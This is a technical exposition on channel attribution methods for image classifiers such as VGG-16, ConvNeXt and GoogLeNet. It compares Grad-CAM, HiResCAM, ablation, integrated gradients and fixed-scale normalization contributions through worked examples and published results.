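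Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, treat whole feature maps as the players. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for hundreds of channels, so they approximate them with DeepLIFT. This method replaces the slope of a ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. In the example this ratio is ¼, and DeepLIFT gives the correct values of 1 and 1 at (2, 2). At (2.5, 1.5) it gives 1.25 and 0.75, which match integrated gradients but not the Shapley values.

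Such disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which method is correct is usually a mistake, and that researchers should report the baseline and other choices behind an attribution. The two-channel example supports them, since all four calculations are right and the statement that channel 1 "contributed 4" would be useless without those details.

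### How large the error is in VGG-16

In the two-channel head, $\beta$ is three times the size of the logit. In VGG-16, it is much smaller relative to the logit. Fu and colleagues compared several methods on VGG-16's last convolutional layer, using the ImageNet validation images and the top predicted class. Each method gives every channel a total. They measured two errors. The first is the difference between these totals and the effects of ablating each channel, as a fraction of the sum of the absolute effects. The second is the difference between the sum of the totals and the logit, as a fraction of the logit.

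| Method | Mismatch with ablation | Mismatch with the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0 | 0.145 |

XGrad-CAM, the paper's own method, multiplies each feature map by one number, as the other methods do, but sets that number so that the channel's total equals gradient times activation. The second row therefore measures the first-order approximation. On average, $\beta$ was about 5 percent of the logit, and gradient times activation differed from ablation by 8.5 percent. The ablation effects match themselves by definition, but their sum differed from the logit by 14.5 percent.

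The result is probably good because VGG-16 spreads its evidence over 512 channels, so removing one seldom switches many hidden units on or off. In the two-channel head, removing either channel switches off its only hidden unit. Ablation took 0.735 seconds per picture, compared with 0.021 for XGrad-CAM, because it requires a separate run for every channel.

These averages cover only the class with the highest logit. For a class with a logit near zero, a typical $\beta$ could exceed the logit. Fu and colleagues also note that the relative error can be large for individual channels, though these are usually channels whose removal barely changes the logit. For VGG-16, gradient times activation is a reasonable channel contribution for the predicted class, provided one reports $\beta$ next to it. The result may not hold for a head with fewer channels or larger biases.

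### Removing the biases

Every term of $\beta$ contains a bias, so a ReLU network without biases has $\beta=0$. Srinivas and Fleuret prove this by scaling. In such a network, multiplying the activations by any positive $t$ multiplies every hidden unit and every logit by $t$, so $z(ta)=t\,z(a)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t=1$ gives $a\cdot\nabla z(a)=z(a)$.

The gradient is also the same from zero to $a$, because scaling never switches a unit on or off. Integrated gradients from zero therefore equal gradient times activation, and a single backward pass gives a complete set of contributions.

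But removing biases doesn't make all the methods agree. For $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(F_1-F_2)$ at $(F_1,F_2)=(3,2)$, the logit is 1. Gradient times activation and integrated gradients both give contributions of 3 for $F_1$ and −2 for $F_2$. Ablation gives 1 and −2, and the Shapley values are 2 and −1.

*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* reports that setting all of VGG-16's biases to zero lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The logits mostly shrank by a common factor, which reduced the network's confidence but rarely changed the predicted class. This fits the small $\beta$ that Fu and colleagues measured.

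ResNet-50 stopped working when its biases, including those from batch normalization, were set to zero all at once. It kept over 99 percent of its performance when they were reduced to zero gradually during further training. For a picture of a gazelle, gradient times activation summed to the logit of 20.2 at every layer of the network without biases. In the original network, the logit was 18.3, and the sum was negative at many layers.

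Yet the best maps from ResNet-50 did not improve, and the paper concludes that completeness is not essential for interpretability. It tested the maps by measuring how much of a picture could be removed, using the map as a guide, before the predicted class changed. This is a fair test of a map, but it is not relevant to accounting for a logit, where the goal is completeness.

### Grad-CAM's channel weights

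*Grad-CAM* introduced the most widely used way of drawing a class activation map for networks like VGG-16. It needs no change to the network, so VGG-16 keeps its accuracy, unlike the version that Zhou and colleagues rebuilt with average pooling. For each channel, it averages the gradient over positions and uses the result as the channel's weight:

$$\alpha_{ck} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}, \qquad M_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_{ck}A_k(i,j)\Big).$$

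With average pooling and a linear head, this reproduces the class activation map. The gradient of the logit with respect to $F_k$ is $w_{ck}$, and each activation enters $F_k$ with a factor of $1/HW$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)} = \frac{w_{ck}}{HW}$$

at every position. The average of identical numbers is that number, so $\alpha_{ck}=w_{ck}/HW$. The map is the original one with negative values set to zero, apart from a constant factor that disappears when one rescales it for display.

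In VGG-16 the gradient differs between positions, because the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each channel at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions, which discards those differences. Suppose a channel has activations of 4 and 1 at two positions, and a single linear layer gives them weights of 1 and −3. The channel adds 4 − 3 = 1 to the logit. The average gradient is −1, so Grad-CAM gives the two positions −4 and −1, for a total of −5, which has the wrong sign.

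In general, the true first-order total is

$$G_k = \alpha_{ck}\sum_{i,j}A_k(i,j) + HW\,\mathrm{cov}_k,$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_k$ is the covariance between the channel's gradients and activations over positions. Grad-CAM keeps the first part only. In VGG-16 this loss matters more than the first-order approximation does, since Grad-CAM missed both ablation and the logit by about 30 percent, compared with 8.5 and 5 percent for gradient times activation.

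### HiResCAM and the case for averaging

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* criticizes the averaging step because it can highlight places that the network did not use. HiResCAM leaves it out and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\,A_k(i,j).$$

For the channel with activations of 4 and 1, this gives the correct values, 4 and −3. Summing a channel's products over positions gives $G_k$, so each channel's total is the same under HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM, which differ only in how they distribute it over the map.

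The paper proves that HiResCAM is exact when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, with or without average pooling. The gradients are then the layer's weights, and the products are the terms that the network adds up to get the logit. The proof does not extend to several fully connected layers, and the paper says so, which rules out VGG-16. Sorting heads by pooling and by hidden layers separates the two problems:

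| Head | Example | Exact split by channel | Same gradient at every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, then one linear layer | ResNet-50 | Yes | Yes |
| One linear layer on all positions | The altered ResNet-34 in the HiResCAM paper | Yes | No |
| Pooling, then a hidden layer | MobileNetV3 | No | Yes |
| Hidden layers on all positions | VGG-16 | No | No |

For MobileNetV3, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map, except for a constant factor and how they treat negative values. Averaging the gradients adds no error, so all of the error comes from the hidden layer.

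The HiResCAM paper measured how far HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps were from the locations used by two networks, each of which ended in one fully connected layer without pooling. The distance was zero for HiResCAM and averaged 0.63 to 3.03 for Grad-CAM, depending on the class and the network. HiResCAM's zero follows from the proof, so these figures show how far off Grad-CAM was but don't separately test HiResCAM. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had used the heart and body wall to find lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

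Defenders of averaging reply that it reduces noise. Cai argues that gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, while the feature maps reliably keep the picture's layout. Using one weight per map preserves more of that layout but represents the logit somewhat less accurately. In Cai's tests on VGG-16, multiplying pictures by their heatmaps lowered the network's confidence by an average of 20.4 percent with XGrad-CAM and 25.1 percent with HiResCAM, where a smaller drop is better. In the HiResCAM paper, Grad-CAM was also slightly better than HiResCAM at outlining objects, with an average overlap of 31.8 against 29.1 percent for one network and 29.4 against 28.9 percent for the other.

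These results favor one weight per map for finding objects, but they are weak evidence about how well a map explains the prediction. A broader map leaves more of the picture visible and covers more of the object, whatever the network relied on. Noise is also not an obvious problem so close to the output. Lee and Han point out that gradients at the last convolutional layer pass through only a few layers, and they see the single weight per channel as a leftover from networks with average pooling. The *Grad-CAM* paper attributes an advantage of averaging to noise, but it compared averaging with taking the largest gradient, and the localization errors were almost equal (59.65 and 59.96 percent).

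### Highlighting pixels that cannot matter

In the 2025 conference paper *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau tested the use of a single weight per map in a case where the right answer was known. They used the VGG-16-like network mentioned earlier. Its output does not depend on the lower rows of its last feature maps, because the corresponding weights of the first fully connected layer stayed at zero throughout training. The network still classified 66.5 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 71.5 percent without this restriction.

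They then made pictures with two objects of the same class, one near the top and one in the strip at the bottom that has no influence on the logits. One set combined ImageNet photographs and the other came from an image generator. For each map, they divided its magnitude in the bottom strip by its overall magnitude (both as root sums of squares), so a correct map would score zero.

| Method | Combined photographs | Generated pictures |
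|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the methods Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested that use one weight per map highlighted the bottom object. If a channel detects dogs and the upper dog raises the logit, the channel gets a positive weight, which also brightens the lower dog. They also prove a version of this for a simpler network with random weights and a single linear layer. In that network, with more than 20 channels, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the picture isn't blank, including in the blocked half.

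HiResCAM scores zero because the gradient at a blocked position is zero, however many layers follow. Its values at the other positions are still first-order estimates because of the hidden layers, and the experiment doesn't show that they are exact.

XGrad-CAM does no better than Grad-CAM here, even though its channel totals equal gradient times activation. Even when a channel's total is correct, the map can place part of it on pixels that had no effect. Grad-CAM's totals can also be wrong, because it can assign a contribution to a channel that is active only in the blocked rows.

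## ConvNeXt: a normalisation step between pooling and the linear layer

ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, has a head like ResNet-50's, with average pooling and a single linear layer, but it adds layer normalization between them. This normalization is a much smaller step than VGG-16's hidden layers, but it also makes one channel's effect depend on all the others.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, changed a ResNet-50 step by step to resemble the Swin transformer. When they added separate layers for shrinking the grid, training diverged. They stabilized it by normalizing wherever the resolution changes, including in the head after the final average pooling, and ImageNet accuracy reached 82.0 percent.

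PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.convnext* applies average pooling, layer normalization and the linear layer in that order. The smallest version, ConvNeXt-Tiny, has 768 channels at this point. Its last block ends in an addition with no ReLU, so pooled activations can be negative. The MMPretrain library also pools before the final normalization by default, but has a setting to reverse the order. The means of the normalized feature maps would then go straight into the linear layer, and the logit would again split exactly by channel.

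### Normalized channels and pooled channels

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the step to speed up training. For $K$ pooled activations, it first computes their mean and standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k F_k, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (F_k-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$, which is 0.000001 in PyTorch's ConvNeXt, prevents division by zero. Each channel then gets the normalized activation

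$$N_k = g_k\,\frac{F_k-\mu}{s} + h_k,$$

where the gain $g_k$ and the offset $h_k$ are learned and stay fixed after training. The mean and standard deviation come from the one picture being classified, so they differ between pictures.

The logit is an exact sum over the normalized channels, $z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}N_k$, but not over the pooled ones. If channel 1's pooled activation increases, $\mu$ and $s$ change, and so does every other channel's normalized activation. For the same reason, doubling one channel's pooled activation and halving its weight changes the logit, whereas in ResNet-50 it would not.

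Most of the normalization is harmless, though. Write $u_k = w_{ck}g_k$ for weight times gain, and $\bar u$ for the mean of the $u_k$ over channels. Inserting the definition of $N_k$ gives

$$z_c = B_c + \frac{1}{s}\sum_k u_k(F_k-\mu), \qquad B_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}h_k.$$

Since $\sum_k u_k\mu = K\bar u\mu = \bar u\sum_k F_k$, this becomes

$$z_c = B_c + \sum_k \frac{(u_k-\bar u)\,F_k}{s}.$$

Only the division by $s$ makes the head nonlinear. If we treat $s$ as fixed, the head is linear with new weights and a new bias, and each term of the sum is a channel contribution. The sum is exact for the given image.

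In effect, $s$ is a temperature that varies between pictures and divides every term of the logit except $B_c$. Within one picture, all channels and classes share the same $s$, so it doesn't change the order of a class's channel contributions. It can change which class has the highest logit, because $B_c$ differs between classes. For example, if two classes have constants of 0 and 1 and weighted sums $\sum_k u_k(F_k-\mu)$ of 2 and 0, their logits are 2 and 1 when $s$ is 1, but 0.5 and 1 when $s$ is 4.

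### A worked example

Take three channels with pooled activations $F = (4, 1, 1)$, a class with $u = (1, 1, 0)$, and $B_c = 0$. The mean activation is 2, the deviations from it are 2, −1 and −1, and $s = \sqrt{6/3} = 1.414$. The logit is $(2-1)/1.414 = 0.707$.

For the fixed-scale contributions, $\bar u = 2/3$, so the new weights are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3. Multiplying by the activations and dividing by $s$ gives 0.943, 0.236 and −0.471, which add up to 0.707. Channel 3 has an original weight of zero but a negative contribution, because its activation raises the mean that the normalization subtracts from the other two channels.

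The contributions still depend on the zero point. Adding 1 to every pooled activation changes neither the deviations nor $s$, so every class keeps its logit, but the contributions become 1.179, 0.471 and −0.943. As in ResNet-50, measuring each channel from its average over a set of pictures removes this effect. This is the safer choice here because zero doesn't mean "inactive" in ConvNeXt.

### Why gradient times activation sums to zero

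Multiplying all pooled activations by the same positive number $t$ multiplies $\mu$ and $s$ by $t$ as well. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the normalized activations stay the same, and so does the logit:

$$z_c(tF) = z_c(F).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t=1$ gives

$$\sum_k F_k\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial F_k} = 0.$$

In a ReLU network without biases, the same derivation gave a sum equal to the logit, because the logit grew in proportion to $t$. Here the sum is zero for every picture and class, however high the logit. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) describes a variant that doesn't subtract the mean. Rescaling the input doesn't change this variant's output either, so the sum is again zero.

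For the example, the three values are 0, 0.354 and −0.354. They differ from the fixed-scale contributions because the gradient also counts each channel's effect on $s$:

$$F_k\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial F_k} = \frac{(u_k-\bar u)F_k}{s} - (z_c-B_c)\,\frac{F_k(F_k-\mu)}{K s^2}.$$

The fractions in the last term sum to one, so the gradient subtracts all of $z_c - B_c$, mostly from the channels far above the mean. It subtracts 0.943 from channel 1, which exactly cancels that channel's fixed-scale contribution.

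This is correct for small changes. When the other two activations are both 1, the logit is 0.707 for any value of channel 1 above 1. Raising channel 1 from 4 to 40, for example, multiplies the weighted sum and $s$ by the same factor. But the logit still depends on channel 1, and it falls to −0.707 if that channel drops to zero.

Ablation and integrated gradients give yet other results:

| Method | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Sum |
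|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times normalized activation | 1.414 | −0.707 | 0 | 0.707 |
| Fixed scale | 0.943 | 0.236 | −0.471 | 0.707 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0.354 | −0.354 | 0 |
| Ablation to zero, with $s$ recomputed | 1.414 | 0.315 | −0.273 | 1.456 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.943 | 2.692 | −2.928 | 0.707 |

The values in the last row are complete but close to useless, because they depend on $\epsilon$. On a straight path from zero, the normalized activations almost reach their final values immediately. The logit then stays constant for the rest of the path, while channels 2 and 3 accumulate large attributions that cancel. With $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$ instead of $10^{-6}$, these attributions would be 5.13 and −5.37, although the logit would be practically the same.

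The three-channel example exaggerates the problem with $s$, since channel 1 alone accounts for two thirds of the variance. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a channel five standard deviations above the mean accounts for 25/768 of it, or about 3 percent. Moving that channel to the mean would enlarge the rest of $z_c - B_c$ by about 1.7 percent. If the rest is 10, that adds 0.17 to the logit, which is negligible next to a contribution of 2 but not next to one of 0.2. So for a single channel with a large contribution, the fixed-scale value should be close to the effect of ablating it to the mean. Gradient times activation, however, still sums to zero for any number of channels.

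### Treating the scale as fixed in transformers

Most research on this problem concerns transformers, which usually have layer normalization in every block. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved the zero-sum result with $\epsilon$ included. Passing back through the normalization multiplies the summed attributions by $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\mathrm{Var})$, where Var is the variance of the inputs. In the example, this factor is about 0.0000005.

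They fix this by treating $s$ as a constant when computing the gradient and leaving everything else unchanged. In the example, this turns 0, 0.354 and −0.354 into the fixed-scale contributions. In code, it takes one extra instruction per normalisation layer to stop the gradient from passing through $s$.

They tested it by starting from an empty input and adding words, or parts of an image or molecule, in order of their attributed importance. If the ranking is good, the probability of the right class rises early, so the area under the probability curve is large. On SST-2, a set of movie reviews, the area was 0.847 for plain gradient times input and 0.907 with fixed scales. A similar fix for the attention layers alone gave only 0.855, and both together gave 0.908. Fixing the scales improved the result on all nine datasets, by 0.005 to 0.083. This is good evidence for fixing the scale, but the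 inputs in these tests pass through many normalization layers, and the benefit could be smaller with a single normalization in the head.

A zero sum is easy to overlook because the resulting maps can look fine. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) applied an existing form of relevance propagation to five vision transformers without adapting it to all their layers. The attributions summed to 0.00 times the logit in four of them and 3.08 times in the fifth. In the four with a zero sum, the highest value still fell inside the object in 80 to 93 percent of pictures. With their own rules, which include fixed scales, the sums were no longer degenerate but were still far from complete, ranging from 0.13 to 0.77 of the logit.

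The same can happen with Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt. Because pooling comes first, a channel's gradient is the same at every position, so the map's values average to zero before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones. Nishankar and colleagues nevertheless report a perfect localization score for Grad-CAM on a ConvNeXt, though they warn that the test is easy because the objects in their pictures are large and centered. Comparing the sum of the contributions with the logit is a better check.

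### How far fixed-scale contributions are from ablation

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured what fixing the scale leaves out in GPT-2, a language model that, like ConvNeXt, ends with layer normalization and a linear layer. For each attention head, a component that adds a vector to the model's running total, they compared the fixed-scale contribution to the logit of the correct next word with the change in that logit when they subtracted the vector and recomputed $s$.

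Over 1,000 text sequences, the average difference was 49 percent of the average effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 30 to 66 percent. In a copy of the model given some further ordinary training, it was 58 percent. A third version had every $s$ replaced with a constant, one layer at a time, with further training after each replacement. In that version the difference was exactly zero, as it must be in a linear head.

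The fixed-scale contributions add up for any text. The 49 percent error comes from using them to predict what happens when a component is removed. An attention head can change many activations at once, so it can affect $s$ much more than a single ConvNeXt channel can. I expect a smaller error for single channels, and a larger one for groups of channels removed together.

Fixing the scale can also hide what a component does. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons", which have large weights but shift all the logits by nearly the same amount. An equal shift cancels in the softmax, so these neurons seem hardly to matter when judged by their fixed-scale contributions. But they raise $s$, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less certain. When Baroni and colleagues replaced each of the top three neurons in GPT-2 Medium with its average value, the model's predictions got worse. The same change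 had no effect in the version with constant scales. A ConvNeXt channel could work in the same way, and a list of fixed-scale contributions wouldn't reveal it.

Removing the normalization would make the split exact, and doing so in GPT-2 worsened performance fairly little. On one set of texts, the smallest model's loss rose from 2.79 to 2.88. But the altered models were overconfident, and first-order estimates of the effect of changes deeper inside the smallest model became no more accurate. The contributions would also describe the altered network rather than the original, as with the rebuilt VGGnet of 2015.

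### Batch normalization at test time

Batch normalization does not cause this problem. During training, it computes each channel's mean and standard deviation over a batch of images. At test time it uses stored values, so a channel's normalized activation depends only on that channel.

Suppose a head applied it after pooling, to a channel with a stored mean of 1.5, a stored standard deviation of 0.5, a gain of 1, an offset of 0 and a class weight of 0.4. The channel would add

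$$0.4\cdot\frac{F_k-1.5}{0.5} = 0.8F_k - 1.2$$

to the logit. One can therefore merge the normalization into the linear layer by changing the weight to 0.8 and subtracting 1.2 from the bias term. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) merges batch normalization into neighboring layers in this way before comparing methods.

The split is exact whether or not batch normalization is merged into the linear layer, but the individual contributions differ. For $F_k = 2$, the merged layer gives a contribution of 1.6, while the separate layers give 0.4 because they measure the activation relative to its stored mean. Under batch normalization, multiplying one picture's activations by a constant changes its logits, so gradient times activation need not sum to zero.

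### Cosine-similarity heads

Some classifiers have no linear layer and compare the picture's features with a reference vector $v_c$ for each class, using the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(F, v_c) = \sum_k \frac{F_k\,v_{ck}}{\|F\|\,\|v_c\|}, \qquad \|F\| = \sqrt{\sum_k F_k^2}.$$

The length $\|F\|$ has the same role as $s$. It depends on all the channels, so the sum of the channel contributions is exact for a fixed length. Scaling all the channels together leaves the logit unchanged, so gradient times activation again sums to zero.

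With $F = (4,1,1)$ and $v_c = (1,1,0)$, the similarity is 0.833 and the fixed-length contributions are 0.667, 0.167 and 0. Gradient times activation gives −0.074, 0.120 and −0.046. Channel 1 provides most of the similarity but gets a negative value because the picture already has too much of it compared with the reference, so increasing it would widen the angle between the two vectors.

*New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) expresses layer normalization as centering a vector, dividing the result by its length, and multiplying by $\sqrt K$. ConvNeXt's logit is therefore $B_c$ plus a class-specific constant times the cosine between the centered activations and the centered $u_k$. In the three-channel example, the cosine is 0.5 and the constant is 1.414.

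Liao, Gao and Zhang (2023), in *Feature Activation Map*, use the fixed-length terms to explain models that recognize new classes from a few examples or search for similar images. They also divide each term by the absolute value of the similarity, which turns it into a percentage share that is unstable when the similarity is near zero. To draw a map, they rescale these shares from 0 to 1 and multiply each channel's feature map by its rescaled share. Each channel's activation then counts twice, once in its share and once in its feature map, so the map's values don't add up to the similarity.

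## GoogLeNet: channel contributions from layers before the last

So far, every contribution has belonged to a channel in the last feature maps, which are followed only by the head. But networks often detect recognizable features, such as ears or windows, several layers earlier. In GoogLeNet, channel contributions are exact in the last block and only approximate in earlier layers, so the two can be compared within one network.

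### What lies between mixed4d and the logits

GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, has nine blocks called Inception modules. Each module runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks the resulting feature maps. Researchers who study the trained network call these modules mixed3a to mixed5b. Szegedy and colleagues give the following sizes from mixed4d onwards:

| Point in GoogLeNet | Grid | Channels |
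|---|---|---|
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| After max pooling | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |
| After average pooling | 1 × 1 | 1,024 |

A linear layer then computes the logits, so each mixed5b channel contributes exactly $w_{ck}F_k$, with a fixed weight for each class, as in ResNet-50.

A mixed4d channel has no such fixed weight, because three more modules lie between it and the average pooling, each two convolutions deep with a ReLU after every convolution. Its effect on a logit depends on which later channels are active, so a window detector might raise the "fireboat" logit a lot in one picture and hardly at all in another.

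### Activation times gradient at mixed4d

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) wanted to show which features led GoogLeNet to a classification. They estimated each channel's contribution with the same first-order method as in VGG-16, multiplying gradient by activation and summing over positions. They paired each channel with a synthetic picture of what activates it, so a reader sees, for example, a floppy ear instead of a channel number.

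In the main example, GoogLeNet is given an image of a Labrador retriever, and a floppy-ear detector contributes to the correct class. The network has several such detectors, which respond to ears with slightly different droopiness, length and surroundings. The evidence from one pair of ears can therefore be spread over several channels.

Max pooling also complicates maps of positions, because its gradient goes only to the position with the largest activation in each window, which produces noise and checkerboard patterns. Olah and colleagues instead divided the gradient among the positions in proportion to their activations, and canceled the checkerboard patterns separately.

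Suppose a window has activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the logit rises by 1 for each unit of the pooled value. The ordinary gradient gives the first position a contribution of 4 and the others nothing, yet setting the first activation to zero would lower the pooled value only from 4 to 3. Sharing the gradient in proportion to the activations gives contributions of 2, 1.125, 0.125 and 0. The resulting map is smoother, but the contributions add up to 3.25 instead of 4.

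Olah and colleagues listed several weaknesses of their approach, including that adding over positions loses information. A mixed4d channel can raise the logit by 3 at one position and lower it by 3 at another, for a total contribution of zero. This can't happen at mixed5b, where a channel's weight is the same at every position and no activation is negative.

Another problem is the long tail of channels with small contributions, which would take a person hours to check. Non-negative matrix factorization shortens the list by grouping channels and positions that tend to be active together. The groups are easier to read, but each set applies to only one image.

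They also worried that contributions might be "path-dependent", that is, dependent on the order in which the channels become active on the way from the baseline to the picture. This problem is closely related to the question of what we can infer from a contribution about the effect of removing a channel.

### Why completeness doesn't predict removal

Suppose two floppy-ear channels feed a later channel that needs only one of them:

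$$z = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - F_1 - F_2).$$

Both activations are 2 in this picture, so the logit is 2. The logit would still be 2 if only one activation were 2, and it would be 0 if both were 0.

| Method | Ear channel 1 | Ear channel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation of one channel at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, both channels rising together | 1 | 1 | 2 |
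| Integrated gradients, channel 1 rising first | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last two rows are both complete, since each accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 2. They differ because the logit stops rising once the activations add up to 2. If channel 1 rises first, it gets all the credit. This is the path dependence that worried Olah and colleagues.

Removing one channel doesn't change the logit because the other channel is enough, but neither complete row predicts this. In the two-channel example from the VGG-16 section, each channel also had an integrated-gradients contribution of 1, but removing either lowered the logit by 2 because the hidden unit needed both.

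To see why, write $e_1$ for the rise in the logit when only channel 1 is present, $e_2$ for the rise when only channel 2 is present, and $e_{12}$ for whatever is left over when both are:

$$z(F_1,F_2) - z(0,0) = e_1 + e_2 + e_{12}.$$

Removing channel 1 from the full picture lowers the logit by $e_1 + e_{12}$, and removing channel 2 lowers it by $e_2 + e_{12}$. The sum of these effects includes the interaction $e_{12}$ twice, but a complete set of contributions can include it only once, so contributions can be complete and match both removals only if $e_{12}$ is zero. For the ear channels, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are both 2 and $e_{12}$ is −2. In the example where both channels are necessary, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are both 0 and $e_{12}$ is 2.

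Channels don't interact at mixed5b, because the logit is a sum of their separate contributions, but at mixed4d any two channels that feed the same later channel can interact. Completeness requires only that the contributions add up to the change in the logit when all 528 channels are set to their baseline together. Ancona and colleagues explain that one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to describe nonlinear interactions.

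They also give an example in which the better ranking method depends on how many pixels are deleted. They deleted pixels in order of importance from images given to a network that classifies handwritten digits. At first, the logit changed faster when they ranked pixels by the effect of removing each one alone. After about 20 pixels, the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a more general result about methods that are complete and that treat a feature on its own when it doesn't interact with others. Such methods, which include integrated gradients, can be wrong, with significant probability, about how even very simple models behave when their inputs change.

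### Comparing contributions with removal in GoogLeNet

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, tested this on GoogLeNet, using channels from layers between mixed3a and mixed5b. Their measure, conductance, extends integrated gradients to hidden layers. It brightens the picture gradually from black and adds up the part of the logit's change that passes through each channel. For a channel with activation $y$, at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from black to the actual picture, this is

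$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

The picture and the earlier layers thus determine the order in which the channels rise. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that conductance is equivalent to integrated gradients along a path that need not be straight. Conductance is complete within each layer, so the contributions of the channels in mixed4d sum to the whole change in the logit, and so do those of the channels in mixed5b. Adding the contributions from both layers would count that change twice.

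For each of 100 ImageNet pictures, Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten channels with the highest conductance, switched them off one at a time and recorded the drop in the top logit. They repeated this for other measures. The correlation with the drop was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.07 for activation alone.

The complete measure therefore predicted the effect of removing a channel less well than gradient times activation, which isn't complete. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this partly an artifact, because removing a single channel is much like taking a gradient. That is a fair reason not to rank the methods by this test alone, but gradient times activation is still the better choice for predicting what a single removal would do. The correlation of 0.92 may overstate how well it works at mixed4d, because the channels could come from mixed5b, where gradient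 times activation equals the effect of removal exactly.

Channels chosen by conductance distinguished classes better than channels chosen by gradient times activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose a few channels with each measure and trained a simple classifier on them to tell five classes apart. Over four sets of classes, accuracy with five channels was 68.9 percent for conductance and 56.9 percent for gradient times activation. With 20 channels, the accuracies were closer, at 87.8 and 84.4 percent.

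Removing channels in groups also had large effects. On average, it took 3.7 removals to change the network's prediction, and only 3 of the 100 pictures needed more than ten. So removing a few channels can be enough to change a prediction, even though many small contributions remain.

Olah and colleagues defended attribution near the output against the worry about path dependence with two arguments. They said that the mapping between adjacent layers is "essentially linear", and that in their experience attribution between high-level features near the output is much more consistent than attribution to pixels. The first argument is a little too strong for whole GoogLeNet modules, which contain ReLUs between their convolutions. The second seems plausible and fits the correlation of 0.92, but they offer no measurements to support it.

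Fel and colleagues prove that, for a linear last layer, gradient times activation, integrated gradients, removal and RISE all reach the best possible scores on three standard tests of faithfulness. The proof would cover mixed5b but not mixed4d.

### Turning a whale into a shark

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) tested attributions in GoogLeNet another way, by using them to predict what the network would do with a new picture. They ran a million ImageNet pictures through the network and recorded the activations of all channels at one random position in each. They arranged these million lists on a plane so that similar ones were close together, divided the plane into cells and averaged the lists in each cell. For each average, they generated a picture of what the network had detected. They also estimated how much each cell supported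 each class by averaging gradient times activation over the lists in it.

Carter and colleagues note that the calculation is straightforward at mixed5b because the path from there to the logits is linear. They use a linear approximation at earlier layers, such as mixed4d. Mixed4d also gives a different kind of explanation from mixed5b, because the activations that support "fireboat" there show separate parts, such as windows, cranes and water. The windows support "fireboat" strongly but "streetcar" even more, so they can't explain why the network scores "fireboat" higher. Water and buildings in the background distinguish the two classes better.

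The researchers therefore compared classes in pairs, plotting cells by the difference between their attributions to the two classes, which is the approximate counterpart of splitting a logit difference. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", they found a detector on the shark side that seemed to respond to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. At mixed5b, the same detector supported various ball classes, "baseball" most strongly.

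This suggested that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale might make the network more likely to classify it as a shark. Pasting a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale changed the top class to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

Other pairs gave similar predictions. A round, shiny, metallic feature that strongly supported "steam locomotive" also contributed more to "scuba diver" than to "snorkel", apparently because it resembled an air tank. Noodles contributed more to "wok" than to "frying pan", but the difference was smaller, and pasting in noodles lowered the original class's score less. This one example suggests that the size of the difference matters as well as its direction.

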